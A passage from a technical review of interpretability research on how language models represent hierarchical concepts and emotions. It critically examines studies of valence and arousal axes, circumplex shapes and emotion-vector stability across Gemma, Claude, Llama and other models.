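Each unembedding vector belongs to a single token, so it can't represent "Babe Ruth" or "New York Times Company". *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) instead uses activations from intermediate layers. It looks for a linear map from a child concept to its parent in five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

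1. Give the model a sentence that links a child to its parent, such as "Tokyo is part of Japan".
2. Take the activation on the last token of the child's name at an earlier layer, and the average activation over the parent's name at a later layer.
3. Measure how small changes in the child's activation alter the parent's, and average this over many examples. The result is a matrix W and a constant b, with parent ≈ W × child + b.
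4. Run the map backwards, with an approximate inverse of W, to turn each parent into a direction among the children's activations.

The researchers fit a separate map for each domain and each level of the hierarchy. They test the maps on branches left out of the fit. For example, they train on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then test on Asia and Africa. They also keep only the facts the model already gets right.

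Accuracy is the share of children whose activation has its largest inner product with the direction for the correct parent. Causality is the share of edits that succeed. For example, to change the parent of Paris from France to Germany, the researchers subtract the direction for France and add the direction for Germany at every layer. The edit succeeds if the model then assigns Germany a higher probability than France.

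| Method, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each parent's children | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Linear classifier | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Child-to-parent maps | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Shuffling the parent labels reduced accuracy to below 0.02 in all four models tested. Random directions of the same length almost never changed an answer in Llama 3.1 8B (0.0014).

High accuracy didn't guarantee successful edits. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, accuracy was 0.80 but causality was 0.12. When a map was moved from one domain to another, accuracy often stayed high, but edits mostly failed. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the directions that affect the output lie in different subspaces for different domains, but argue that the domains share an internal organisation. Their evidence comes from persistent homology, which grows a ball around each point and records when clusters merge and loops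 appear. On this measure, the domains differed from each other by 1.88 on average, and from random vectors and ordinary text collections by 4.87. The shared feature could just be that the points form clusters, so a closer comparison would use flat sets of categories, with no hierarchy.

The most informative experiment edits only the direct parent and then tests whether the higher levels change too. Moving Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also changed its region from Western Asia to Northern Africa, and its continent from Asia to Africa. Across all such edits to locations in Llama 3.1 8B, the country changed as intended in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. When the new country was on the same continent, the model kept the right continent 85% of the time. If the percentages cover the same places, the continent must have changed without the country in about a third of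 cases. The direction for a country may therefore carry information about the continent directly, and the model apparently doesn't derive the region from the country and then the continent from the region.

### Concepts as lists of attributes

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) defines a concept by its attributes, such as "can fly" and "lays eggs" for a bird. A right angle between parent and refinement doesn't show these attributes. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, which divide the space in two, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Adding an attribute makes the region smaller, so the region for birds of prey, which can fly and hunt, lies inside the region for things that fly.

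To compare two concepts, Xiong records how far each extends along every attribute's direction and scales these profiles to length 1. The score for "A is a kind of B" is

Σ φ(B_m) σ(A_m) / Σ φ(B_m)

where A_m and B_m are the values for attribute m, φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) measures how well A satisfies them. Unlike a distance, this score has a direction. Suppose bird has the profile (1, 0) for flying and hunting, and eagle has (0.71, 0.71). "An eagle is a kind of bird" then scores 0.67 and "a bird is a kind of eagle" scores 0.62. The order is right, but the margin is small.

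Xiong tested three models on WordNet's animals, plants, food, events and cognition. GPT-4o listed the attributes and decided which concepts have them, so the labels partly reflect a language model's judgment. On animals, directions fitted to these labels predicted the attributes of Llama 3.1 8B's concepts with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 82.5%, against 63.7% for a simpler method based on averages and 45.3% for random directions. For "is a kind of" relations, the three scores were 77.1%, 66.7% and 47.3%. The fitted directions beat both baselines in nearly every case, but on plants in Mistral 7B they scored 57.1%, below the 60.5% for averages.

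Xiong also proves that the regions form a lattice, in which any two concepts have a most specific concept above them and a most general one below. The proof is little evidence about language models, because any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes produces a lattice, even if its entries are meaningless. The more important test is whether the lattice matches a real taxonomy. The method returns "predator", "animal" and "canine" as concepts above both dog and wolf, which is reasonable. But it returns "horse", "pony" and "stallion" as concepts below both horse and zebra, though nothing is both a horse and a zebra.

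### Function or statistics

Park and colleagues largely agree with Nava and Wyart about the geometry of Gemma's unembedding vectors, but the two groups disagree about its cause. Park and colleagues argue that the right angles let a model change one level of a hierarchy without disturbing the levels below. Nava and Wyart write that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

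The statistical account has the better evidence so far. It needs only one assumption, which has been checked in Wikipedia, and it predicts more. The word counts imply that coarse splits account for more of the spread than fine ones, and Gemma's vectors broadly follow that order. Right angles alone don't imply this, because they don't determine the length of each refinement. The statistical account also predicts that the cosines should be near 0 but not exactly 0, whereas under the functional account every deviation from 0 has to be error.

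But Nava and Wyart have shown that word counts are sufficient in word embeddings, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet extended the theory to transformer training. The two accounts are also partly compatible. A model that learns which words occur together will end up with directions that change "animal" while leaving "bird" and "mammal" mostly unchanged, and later computations could use them.

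Testing a model on a taxonomy that it can't get from word counts would help to separate the two accounts. A prompt could introduce invented species and state which group each belongs to, with all the names appearing equally often and equally close together. If the invented groups still showed a parent part and perpendicular refinements on held-out members, pairwise counts couldn't fully explain the geometry. The edits by Sakata and colleagues already provide some evidence beyond counts, because they change a running model's answers about a city's country and continent. But they don't test for right angles, and they work best in different subspaces for different domains, which neither account predicts.

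## Testing emotion vectors for valence and arousal

Ratings of valence and arousal give two numbers for each emotion, whereas a calendar or taxonomy gives a distance between every pair of concepts. Researchers therefore usually test one axis at a time, comparing the emotion vectors' first principal component with people's valence ratings and the second with their arousal ratings. The first component usually matches the valence ratings at some layer. The second matches the arousal ratings in some studies but not in others, partly because of the test itself.

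### Claude and Gemma side by side

Sofroniew and colleagues ran the test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell repeated it on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using the story pipeline described earlier, and reports the results for both models:

| | Gemma 2 27B (base) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first component | 26.7% | about 27% |
| Variance on the second component | 13.4% | about 14% |
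| First component and valence ratings | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Second component and arousal ratings | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Claude's variance shares are approximate because the charts in the original paper give 27% and 14%, while a caption gives 26% and 15%.

The ratings come from a 1977 study by Russell and Albert Mehrabian, in which 300 people rated 151 emotion terms. Only 45 of those terms are among the 171 emotions with vectors. Hollowell computed the components from all 171 vectors and the correlations from the 45 rated emotions. In Gemma, the first component runs from optimistic, kind and cheerful to terrified, hysterical and frightened. The second runs from playful, outraged and indignant to nostalgic, serene and depressed.

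To see how much the correlations depend on which emotions have ratings, Hollowell resampled the 45 emotions 10,000 times. The 95% intervals were 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Both of Claude's correlations fall inside these intervals, so the gap between 0.72 and 0.81 could be due to which emotions were rated. Hollowell also shuffled the ratings among the emotions 5,000 times, and no shuffle matched either correlation, so chance is unlikely to explain the correlations themselves.

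Gemma's first component correlates with arousal at −0.13, and its second correlates with valence at −0.02. Both correlations are weak, so the two components aren't a rotated mixture of valence and arousal.

The close match in variance shares is weaker evidence than it looks because the first component's share in Gemma varies by layer, from about 27% to 43%. The analysis used one of the layers where the share is lowest. Hollowell had fixed that layer in advance, but a different rule for choosing the layer would have given a different share.

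If the gap in valence is real, instruction training may explain some of it, since Claude has had such training and the base Gemma model has not. In the follow-up on six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.77 for the instruction-tuned 27B model, about halfway between the base model's and Claude's. The correlation was also 0.05 to 0.06 higher after tuning at the two smaller sizes.

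### Why arousal did not count as replicated

Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, even though Gemma's arousal correlation is almost identical to Claude's. To count, an axis had to match the original result and stay in place when the set of emotions or the layer changed. The valence axis met these requirements, but the arousal axis moved when either one changed.

When Hollowell recomputed the components from only the 45 rated emotions, arousal shifted away from the second component. The same happened in about two-thirds of random sets of 27 emotions, where arousal's median correlation with that component was 0.43. This probably explains an apparent conflict with *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, which used 27 emotions and, by Hollowell's account, found no single component that correlated with arousal above 0.54. The choice of ratings matters less. With all 171 vectors, the second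 component correlated with arousal at 0.64 and 0.50 in two newer sets of ratings.

The second component is easy to disturb because it explains only slightly more variance than the third (13.4% versus 11.6%, a ratio of 1.15). When two eigenvalues are this close, a small change in the data can rotate the two components' axes far within the plane they span.

Positions on different components are uncorrelated across all 171 emotions, but in a smaller set they will usually be slightly correlated. If the variances stay the same, the axes then turn by an angle θ, where

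tan 2θ = 2c / (λ₂ − λ₃)

Here c is the covariance between positions on the two components, and λ₂ and λ₃ are their variances. A correlation of 0.13 would be ordinary in a random sample of 45 of the 171 emotions. It would make c about 1.6 percentage points and turn the second and third axes by about 30 degrees. The same correlation between the first and second components would turn their axes by only about 10 degrees, because their variances are 13 percentage points apart. In practice the variances change too, so the second and third components can also swap places.

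The follow-up tested all six Gemma models in this way. With the components computed from the 45 rated emotions, arousal matched the third component in every model, with a correlation of 0.67 to 0.77, so the arousal axis was still present and had only changed rank. The rank was also uncertain. When Hollowell resampled the 45 emotions, arousal matched the second component in 25 to 36% of the draws, depending on the model.

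The instability comes from the choice of emotions, which a researcher makes before collecting any activations. Adding more stories wouldn't help, because each emotion vector already averages over 1,200 of them, and resampling the stories changed the arousal correlation in the base 27B model by only about 0.01.

### Arousal across the layers

The second test of stability compared layers at different depths. This table gives Hollowell's averages for groups of layers in Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers numbered from 0. The first row uses only the model's input embeddings. Similarity to layer 31 is the cosine between a layout's table of pairwise cosines and the same table for layer 31.

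| Layers | Similarity to layer 31 | Variance on first component | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 0.88 | 23% | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0–11 | 0.89 | 29% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 12–21 | 0.90 | 35% | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 22–26 | 0.98 | 29% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 27% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 27% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 41–45 | 0.95 | 32% | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The valence correlation rises across the layers and then levels off. The arousal correlation is weak on average before layer 27, but averaging hides changes of sign. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so Hollowell used the same sign convention for all layers. Under this convention, the arousal correlation was −0.28 at layer 10, +0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and it stayed positive from layer 27 onward.

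The second component's correlation with arousal jumps at layer 27 mostly because the direction that best fits arousal turns toward that component, not because arousal suddenly appears there. In a regression on the second and third components together, the correlation with arousal is 0.71 at layer 26 and 0.75 at layer 31, so the two components jointly capture arousal nearly as well at layer 26 as at layer 31. The second component alone has an absolute correlation with arousal of 0.41 at layer 26 and 0.67 at layer 31. If positions on the two components are uncorrelated across the rated emotions, the direction that best fits arousal is about 55 degrees from the second component at layer 26 and about 27 degrees at layer 31.

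In the follow-up, the second component's correlation with arousal also varied between models, from 0.36 to 0.67 across the six, while the joint correlation stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. The joint correlation therefore gives little evidence that larger models represent arousal better, although the second component's correlation rises from 0.50 in the 2B base model to 0.67 in the 27B one. That rise also depends on how the layer number was rounded. Two-thirds of the 2B model's 26 layers is 17.33, so Hollowell used layer 17. At layer 18, the correlation is 0.66, almost the same as in the 27B model.

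Gemma's layout contains a direction that follows people's arousal ratings, but that direction is not the second principal component, which depends partly on which words are in the list.

### What a similarity of 0.88 can hide

The embedding row of the table comes from a baseline that doesn't run the language model. For each story, Hollowell averaged the fixed input vectors of all tokens from the 50th onward, then built the emotion vectors as before. These averages depend on which words a story contains but not on their order. A story can't name its emotion, but its words can still hint at it, as when a story about fear mentions a pounding heart.

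This average of word vectors already has a similarity of 0.88 to the layout at layer 31, and afraid and scared already have a cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.99 at layer 31. The layers add more than these similarities show, because valence rises from 0.48 to 0.72 between the embeddings and layer 31, and arousal from 0.18 to 0.67.

A rough calculation from the eigenvalues shows how both can be true. In a comparison of two Gram matrices, each component counts in proportion to the square of its variance share. The participation ratio at layer 31 is 8.4, so the squared shares add up to 1/8.4, or 0.119. The first component contributes 0.267², which is 60% of that total, and the second contributes 0.134², which is 15%. Removing only the second component would give a similarity of √(1 − 0.15), or 0.92, so a layout could lose its entire arousal axis and still score above 0.9. The calculation uses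 inner products where Hollowell compares cosines, so the exact figure would differ somewhat.

Hollowell concludes that the network "has to build arousal for itself". The contrast between 0.18 and 0.67 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the 0.18 is also a correlation with the second component alone. In layers 0 to 26, arousal correlated best with the first or third component, and the same could be true of the embeddings. Earlier work that Hollowell cites found valence but not arousal among the leading components of static word vectors, even though people's emotion ratings could be recovered from the vectors. A regression of arousal on several components of the embedding layout, tested on emotions left out of the fit, would show how much information about arousal the embeddings already contain.

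In all six Gemma models, the embeddings gave a higher correlation for valence (about 0.5) than for arousal (below 0.2).

### Families with movable borders

Sofroniew and colleagues also sorted the 171 emotions into ten families, and Hollowell did the same for Gemma. Both used k-means, which starts from random centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. Different random starts can produce different groups.

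Gemma's families look sensible. One contains happy, thrilled and triumphant, and another contains ashamed, guilty and remorseful. But some emotions change family from run to run. Hollowell ran the method with 50 random starts and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings agree on whether each pair of emotions belongs together. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. It averaged 0.69 across pairs of runs, and the lowest value was 0.47.

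Gemma's groupings had an average agreement of 0.66 with Claude's published one, almost as high as their agreement with each other, so they give no clear evidence that the models differ. The joy, anger and fear families matched best and were also among those that changed least between runs. Emotions such as infatuated, embarrassed and bored moved between families from run to run.

Hollowell also measured what share of each emotion's ten nearest neighbours belong to its own family. The average was 76%, with 95% for anger, 58% for compassionate warmth and 28% for tiredness. The last two figures are misleading because those families are too small to reach 100%. The tiredness family has four members, so at most three of an emotion's ten neighbours can come from it, and 28% is close to the maximum of 30%. Compassionate warmth has eight members and a maximum of 70%. Hollowell attributes the low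 score for tiredness to the family's size but describes the warm emotions as a boundary zone, although family size also explains part of their low score.

### Emotion vectors on ordinary text

All the vectors come from stories written on request, so Hollowell checked whether their layout also appears in other text. Hollowell measured each vector's response to each token as the inner product of the vector and the token's activation, then correlated the responses for every pair of emotions across 831,703 tokens. The agreement between these 14,535 correlations and the cosines between the vectors was 0.907. Removing differences between documents lowered it only to 0.895.

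The number is high partly for mathematical reasons. For two emotion vectors u and v, the correlation between their responses is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token activations. If the activations spread equally in every direction, this is exactly the cosine between u and v, whatever the text is about. Two vectors that point almost the same way will rise and fall together on tax law as well as on love letters. Real activations don't spread equally, so the agreement isn't guaranteed. But the cleaning step had already removed the directions along which neutral text varies most, which should make the remaining spread more even. A better baseline would rotate all 171 vectors together at random, which preserves their cosines, and repeat the test on the same tokens. Without it, the 0.907 shows that the vectors keep their relations on new text, but not that those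 relations have anything to do with emotion there.

The tokens were also a selected sample, taken from the 723 documents out of 47,274 that produced the strongest responses, because Hollowell had stored token-by-token responses only for those.

Vectors for similar emotions often respond most strongly to the same passages, which blurs the finer distinctions on the map. For sixteen fear-related emotions, Hollowell listed the twenty passages that each vector responded to most. The 320 entries came from only 72 distinct places in the text, and the lists for "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages. Someone monitoring a model with these vectors could probably tell fear from joy, but would learn little from a reading of "frightened" instead of "scared".

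### One writer for all the stories

The follow-up found similarities above 0.99 between the models' tables of cosines in all nine comparisons. All six Gemma models read the same stories by Claude, so this agreement could come from the stories.

A stricter experiment shows how much the stories might contribute. Hollowell fitted a rotation from one model's vectors to another's on four-fifths of the emotions and used it to predict the vectors for the rest. Nearly every prediction was closest to the correct emotion's vector. When Hollowell used stories on 50 of the topics for one model and on the other 50 for the second, the predictions were still right for 87 to 92% of emotions. But counting the words in the stories, with no language model or fitted rotation, matched the emotions across the two sets of topics 88% of the time. The vocabulary that Claude uses for each emotion is therefore enough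 to produce this level of agreement.

Claude wrote both sets of stories, which helps the comparison between Claude and Gemma because both models were given the same kind of material. But the models differ in developer, architecture and training, and the two sets of stories weren't identical, so a difference in the results could come from any of these. Testing whether the map extends beyond Claude's fiction would require stories by people or by another model.

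### Other open models

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, the June 2026 study in which two open models each wrote a set of stories, van der Ben and colleagues tested every layer against a newer set of ratings. The highest correlations between the first component and valence were:

| | Apertus stories | Gemma stories |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 0.72 (layer 23) | 0.76 (layer 31) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79 (layer 13) | 0.83 (layer 16) |

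These values are close to Claude's 0.81, but each comes from the best of 31 or 40 layers, whereas Hollowell's comes from one layer chosen beforehand. At the layers that Hollowell's two-thirds rule would select, the correlations are 0.69 and 0.57 in Apertus-8B but only 0.02 and 0.10 in Gemma-4-E4B.

In Gemma-4-E4B, valence seems to persist after the first component stops correlating with it. On the Gemma stories, the correlation falls from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17. One layer rarely changes the representation that much, since it only adds to the residual stream. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the overall layout stayed similar, with a centred kernel alignment of at least 0.73 between any two layers. Most likely, some other difference between the stories became the first component and valence moved to a lower one, as arousal does in Gemma 2. Correlating valence with the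 next few components would test this.

The peak arousal correlations on the Apertus stories, 0.17 and 0.21, may be due to chance. With 171 emotions, a correlation between unrelated quantities is typically about 0.08 in size, and the largest of 40 independent correlations would average about 0.19. Neighbouring layers aren't independent, so the peak expected by chance is somewhat lower, but 0.17 and 0.21 are still weak evidence of an arousal axis. The peaks above 0.4 on the Gemma stories are well above what chance would produce.

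Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the Gemma stories contain more variation in intensity and more physical signs of arousal, but they haven't checked this. They scored only the second component, so the results can't show whether the Apertus stories lacked signs of arousal or whether arousal appeared in the third component instead. Hollowell proposes a measure that would distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would fix a small set of components and a range of layers in advance, then test how well those components together predict the arousal of emotions left out of the fit.

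## Whether emotions form a circle, a disc or a V

Axes that match valence and arousal don't imply a circle. For the six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell required the first two components to correlate significantly with people's valence and arousal ratings, with a weaker correlation for arousal. Emotions spread evenly over a square could pass that test. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell also found emotions in all four quadrants: outraged and nervous at the upper left, excited and playful at the upper right, loving and hopeful at the lower right, and depressed and sullen at the lower left. This is closer to Russell's circumplex, but emotions filling a disc would also occupy all four quadrants.

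### What a circumplex requires

Psychologists also look for circumplexes in questionnaires, and have worked out criteria for recognising them. Acton and Revelle (2004), in *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure*, list four properties:

- **Constant radius:** all items are equally far from the centre.
- **Equal spacing:** there are no large gaps around the circle.
- **Interstitiality:** items fall between the axes as well as on them.
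- **No preferred rotation:** any two perpendicular axes describe the layout equally well.

They simulated data with and without these properties to see which of ten statistics responded. One was sensitive to axes of unequal length, and four others distinguished items spread around the circle from items bunched on the axes. In *circ.tests*, the manual page for a software version of the best tests, Revelle advises comparing any result with simulated examples of the pure cases.

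In a circumplex, similarity also falls with distance around the circle from an item, then rises again past the opposite point. *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families* gives an example with six types of career interest, measured in 4,545 people. Interest in practical work correlates with the other five, in order around the circle, at 0.38, 0.08, −0.03, 0.19 and 0.29.

Under this rule, every pair of items closer together on the circle should be more similar than every pair farther apart. Eight evenly spaced items form eight pairs of neighbours, eight pairs 90 degrees apart, eight pairs 135 degrees apart and four pairs of opposites, which gives 288 predictions. *Development and Validation of a Circumplex Measure of the Interpersonal Culture* scores a questionnaire by the share of predictions that hold minus the share that fail. A perfect circle scores 1 and a random layout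 scores about 0. A positive score is only weak evidence of a circle, because two tight clumps of four neighbours each would score 0.39 if ties count as neither holding nor failing.

In the same questionnaire, the first two components explain 42.4% and 34.7% of the variance, a ratio of 1.2, so the axes are nearly equal. In Hollowell's six Gemma models, the ratio is between 2.0 and 2.5, so the emotion map is about 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as it is wide. The word list may be partly responsible, since a list with many very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions but few with very high or very low arousal would stretch the map along the pleasantness axis.

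Constant radius is the most debatable requirement for emotions. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett describes distance from the centre of Russell's map as the intensity of a feeling, and Russell expected moderate feelings to fall towards the middle. On this view, emotions should fill a disc, with annoyance nearer the centre than rage, whereas a ring would place both at the same distance.

### Axes fitted to the expected answer

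Sun, Lu and colleagues make the most direct claim for a circle in *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, released in April 2026. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models in four steps:

1. Compute a vector for each of the 27 GoEmotions categories by averaging the model's last-token activations on comments with that label and subtracting the average for neutral comments.
2. Ask the model to rate the valence and arousal of each emotion's name from −1 to 1.
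3. Find the combination of the vectors' principal components that best predicts the valence ratings, and another that best predicts the arousal ratings. The method, ridge regression, penalises large weights.
4. Make the two directions perpendicular, project the emotion vectors onto them and fit a circle to the result.

In Llama, positions along the fitted directions correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, so the plot reproduces 94% of the variance in the valence ratings and 76% in the arousal ratings. If the model's ratings of the 27 words lie roughly on a circle, the vectors will appear to lie on one too.

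The regression could partly match even meaningless ratings. With ten components and no penalty, it would match random ratings of 27 emotions at a correlation of about 0.62. With all 26 components, it would match any ratings perfectly. The penalty reduces this overfitting, but the plot still isn't an independent test of the shape.

Sun and colleagues also argue that their method does not strictly guarantee a circle, because they fit the axes to ratings of single words, whereas the emotion vectors come from passages of text. That is true, but the regression uses the same 27 vectors that are plotted. A stricter test would leave out one emotion at a time, fit the axes to the other 26, and see where the missing emotion falls.

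Sun and colleagues tested the axes on 44,728 new English words that people had rated. Positions on the valence axis correlated with the ratings at up to 0.71, but the best correlation for arousal was 0.23, or about 5% of the variance. The researchers suggest that arousal depends on context, which single words lack. This is plausible, but the circle's vertical axis, arousal, still has little support beyond the emotions used to fit it.

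Replacing the model's ratings of the 27 emotions with human ones raised Llama's arousal correlation from 0.87 to 0.95. The two sets of ratings gave similar valence axes, with cosines above 0.90 at every layer. For arousal, the paper reports only that the cosines exceeded 0.65, so the axes could differ by up to 49 degrees. Hollowell reached an arousal correlation of 0.89 in Gemma with a similar fit to several components. Arousal therefore seems recoverable in several models, but recovering two ratings does not show whether the emotions lie on a circle.

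### A score that favours a V

To measure how round the layout is, Sun and colleagues use a circularity score:

circularity = mean distance from the fitted centre / standard deviation of those distances

This is the reciprocal of the spread used in the ring test for weekdays. Here are their three results among the scores that simple shapes would get with many points:

| Layout | Circularity |
|---|---|
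| Perfect circle | no upper limit |
| V with a right angle | 9.1 |
| Ellipse 1.4 times as long as wide | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 5 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 6 | 3.13 |
| Evenly filled disc | 2.83 |
| Qwen3 14B, layer 24 | 2.76 |
| Round normal cloud | 1.91 |

Qwen3 14B scores slightly below a filled disc, so its result gives no evidence of a ring. Qwen3 8B scores only slightly above a filled disc. Llama's 4.08 is the best evidence for an empty centre, but 27 emotions are too few for a precise measurement. If 27 points fell at random over a disc, the score would have a standard deviation of about 0.45, and scores from about 2.1 to 4 would be ordinary.

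The three scores also come from different layers. If Sun and colleagues chose the layer where each model's circle was roundest, chance would produce high scores even more often. Their plot of the circle shows layer 31 of Llama, not layer 5, although they say the geometry is similar across layers.

The V scores high because distances are measured from the centre of the best-fitting circle. A right-angled V is two sides of a square, and this centre is in the middle of that square, halfway between the tips of the V, so all the points are at fairly similar distances from it. The same V would score only 2.6 if distances were measured from the average position of the points.

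A high circularity score therefore doesn't rule out a V. Checking the points' angles around the fitted centre would, because the V leaves a gap of 180 degrees. The score also ignores clumping, as the spread in the weekday test does, so constant radius is informative only together with equal spacing.

### The order around the circle

In *Data-Driven Decoding of Russell's Circumplex Model of Affect* (2026), Belaref, Sadok and colleagues tested the order of eight emotions instead of their distance from a centre. They averaged the embeddings for each emotion, fixed "aroused" in first place, and tried all 5,040 orders of the other seven. For each order, they added up the cosine similarities between neighbours, including the last and first, and chose the order with the highest total.

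They accepted Russell's order in either direction, and two versions that each swapped one pair of similar neighbours. Since an order and its reverse always have the same total, the chance of passing by luck is about 1 in 840. For sentences containing the emotion words, a text encoder passed with depressed and miserable swapped. On podcast transcripts, an encoder trained to recognise emotions put three emotions in the wrong positions. Speech alone, and speech combined with text, gave Russell's exact order.

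The podcast results depend on how Belaref and colleagues selected the data. Listeners had rated each recording for valence and arousal, and the researchers kept only the recordings that fell near one of eight points on Russell's circle, discarding those in between or near the centre. The recordings therefore formed a ring in the human ratings before any model processed them. The results show that the encoders preserve the order around this ring, but not whether emotions in general form a ring or a disc.

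For a second set of speech recordings, which had no such ratings to filter by, the best order was instead fear, anger, happiness, pleasant surprise, disgust, neutral and sadness. This runs roughly from high arousal to low, and Belaref and colleagues suggest that the circle had flattened onto the arousal axis. All these models are encoders for text or speech, so the results are only indirect evidence about large language models.

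### The case for a V

Choi and Weber report a V in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, with neutral at the bottom, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. Some recent work in psychology describes human emotions this way, because stronger feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant, tend to come with higher arousal. Russell's layout instead puts neutral in the centre.

Choi and Weber saw the V in maps drawn from their classifier-based distances, in nearly every layer of Gemma and in all but the early layers of Mistral. They used Procrustes fit to compare the two-dimensional maps with human ratings, for emotions that also appear in ANEW, an older database of word ratings. The fit was better than with shuffled names in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and in 17 of Mistral's 32, including the last 14. In Llama 3 70B Instruct, the fit was significant in 34 of 80 layers.

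These fits are good evidence that the maps reflect human ratings, but weaker evidence that the emotions form a V. Suppose the valence ratings have twice the standard deviation of the arousal ratings. Valence then makes up 80% of the total variance, so a map that placed the emotions along a single line, in order of valence, could fit very well. Testing for a V would require comparing its fit with those of a line, a circle and a disc.

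Choi and Weber's other test uses Isomap, which measures the distance between two points along the shortest route through nearest neighbours, then applies multidimensional scaling to those distances. Modell and colleagues used the same kind of distance. On a V, the route from joy to anger passes through neutral, so Isomap can straighten the V into a line. Choi and Weber measured each map's quality by its trustworthiness, which is 1 if all neighbours on the map were also neighbours in the original data.

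With one dimension, Isomap raised median trustworthiness by 0.161 in Gemma and 0.127 in Mistral, but with two or more it made almost no difference. Choi and Weber cautiously attribute the gain to the V shape. The gain does favour an open curve over a closed ring, because flattening a ring onto a line puts its opposite sides on top of each other whichever distances one uses.

However, Choi and Weber chose the number of neighbours that gave Isomap its best trustworthiness, and ordinary scaling has no equivalent setting to tune. The same tuning didn't help Isomap in higher dimensions, but one-dimensional maps usually have more room for improvement. Running the whole procedure on shuffled distances would show how much of the gain comes from the tuning. They call the bending modest and the emotion spaces almost Euclidean, which is consistent with the spread-out eigenvalues they found.

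### The missing calm emotions

The choice of emotions may explain much of the V. GoEmotions has no categories for calm, boredom or sleepiness, which belong in the lower part of Russell's circle. Its closest category to relaxation is relief, which had 55 correct answers in Gemma, 40 in Mistral and 85 in Llama, all below Choi and Weber's minimum of 100.

Suppose emotions fill a disc with neutral at the centre. If the calm half is missing, the rest form a fan above neutral, with joy on one side, anger on the other and surprise in between. With only 16 to 20 emotions, that fan would be hard to distinguish from a V. A ring would be easier to rule out, because without its calm half it would be an arch with neutral below it, whereas the arms of a V meet at neutral.

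Choi and Weber also found a V in brain recordings from 123 people watching film clips, but the clips covered nine categories, again with no calm or sleepy state. When Yamauchi and Aizawa built their circle of 12 emotions, they also had no datasets with labels such as "sleepy" or "quiet", so they used "calmness" for the lowest level of arousal.

Hollowell's list of 171 emotions is a better test because it includes calm, serene and sleepy. In a perfect V, arousal rises in proportion to the strength of valence, whether pleasant or unpleasant, so the two have a correlation of 1, compared with 0 in an even circle or disc. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.24 between the strength of valence and the second component in Gemma 2 27B. With 171 emotions, the standard error is about 0.08, so the tendency toward a V is probably real but weak. Hollowell also used different texts and distances from Choi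 and Weber, so the longer list may not be the only reason their results differ.

Sun and colleagues could test this with the data they already have. They computed the average activation for neutral to subtract it, but left neutral out of their circle. Plotting it would show whether neutral is in the middle, as in a circle or disc, or at one edge, as in a V.

Sun and colleagues' steering experiment shows a V-shaped pattern in the text that Llama writes. They added the valence or arousal direction to Llama's activations while it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts, and a separate model scored the answers from 1 to 5. At full strength, steering towards positive valence raised the valence score by 0.75 and the arousal score by 0.49, about as much as steering towards higher arousal did (0.50). Steering towards negative valence lowered the valence score by 0.73 and raised the arousal score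 by 0.22. They explain that people tend to rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant language as more intense.

The axes therefore affect the tone of the text, but it is less clear how specific this effect is. Sun and colleagues report that random directions had almost no effect on how often the model refused requests or agreed with users' opinions. Testing how random directions affect tone would be more relevant here. At full strength, steering also caused many answers in the refusal tests to break down, so some of the change in tone may come from damaged text.

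### What a forced circle costs

Yamauchi and Aizawa instead trained models to arrange emotions in a circle. They added a transformer block to each of six pretrained models and trained it on 450 to 500 examples per emotion from each dataset. One training objective pushed all emotions apart equally. Another set the target cosine for each pair of emotions to the cosine of the angle between them on the circle. A third, a compromise, pushed opposite emotions apart more strongly than similar ones.

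They measured how well the texts clustered by emotion with a score called V-measure, which is 1 when the clusters match the labels exactly. They also measured how well the layout matched the circle-based distances described earlier. With a standard transformer block, the first two objectives gave these results:

| | mE5 | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, equal separation | 0.760 | 0.756 | 0.725 |
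| Clustering, circle | 0.717 | 0.643 | 0.579 |
| Match with reference, equal separation | 0.317 | 0.305 | 0.358 |
| Match with reference, circle | 0.757 | 0.747 | 0.728 |

The better match with the reference is unsurprising, because the circular objective trains the model towards nearly the same distances. The decline in clustering is more informative. It was smallest in mE5, the only one of these three models that Yamauchi and Aizawa trained in full. In the other two, they trained only the added block.

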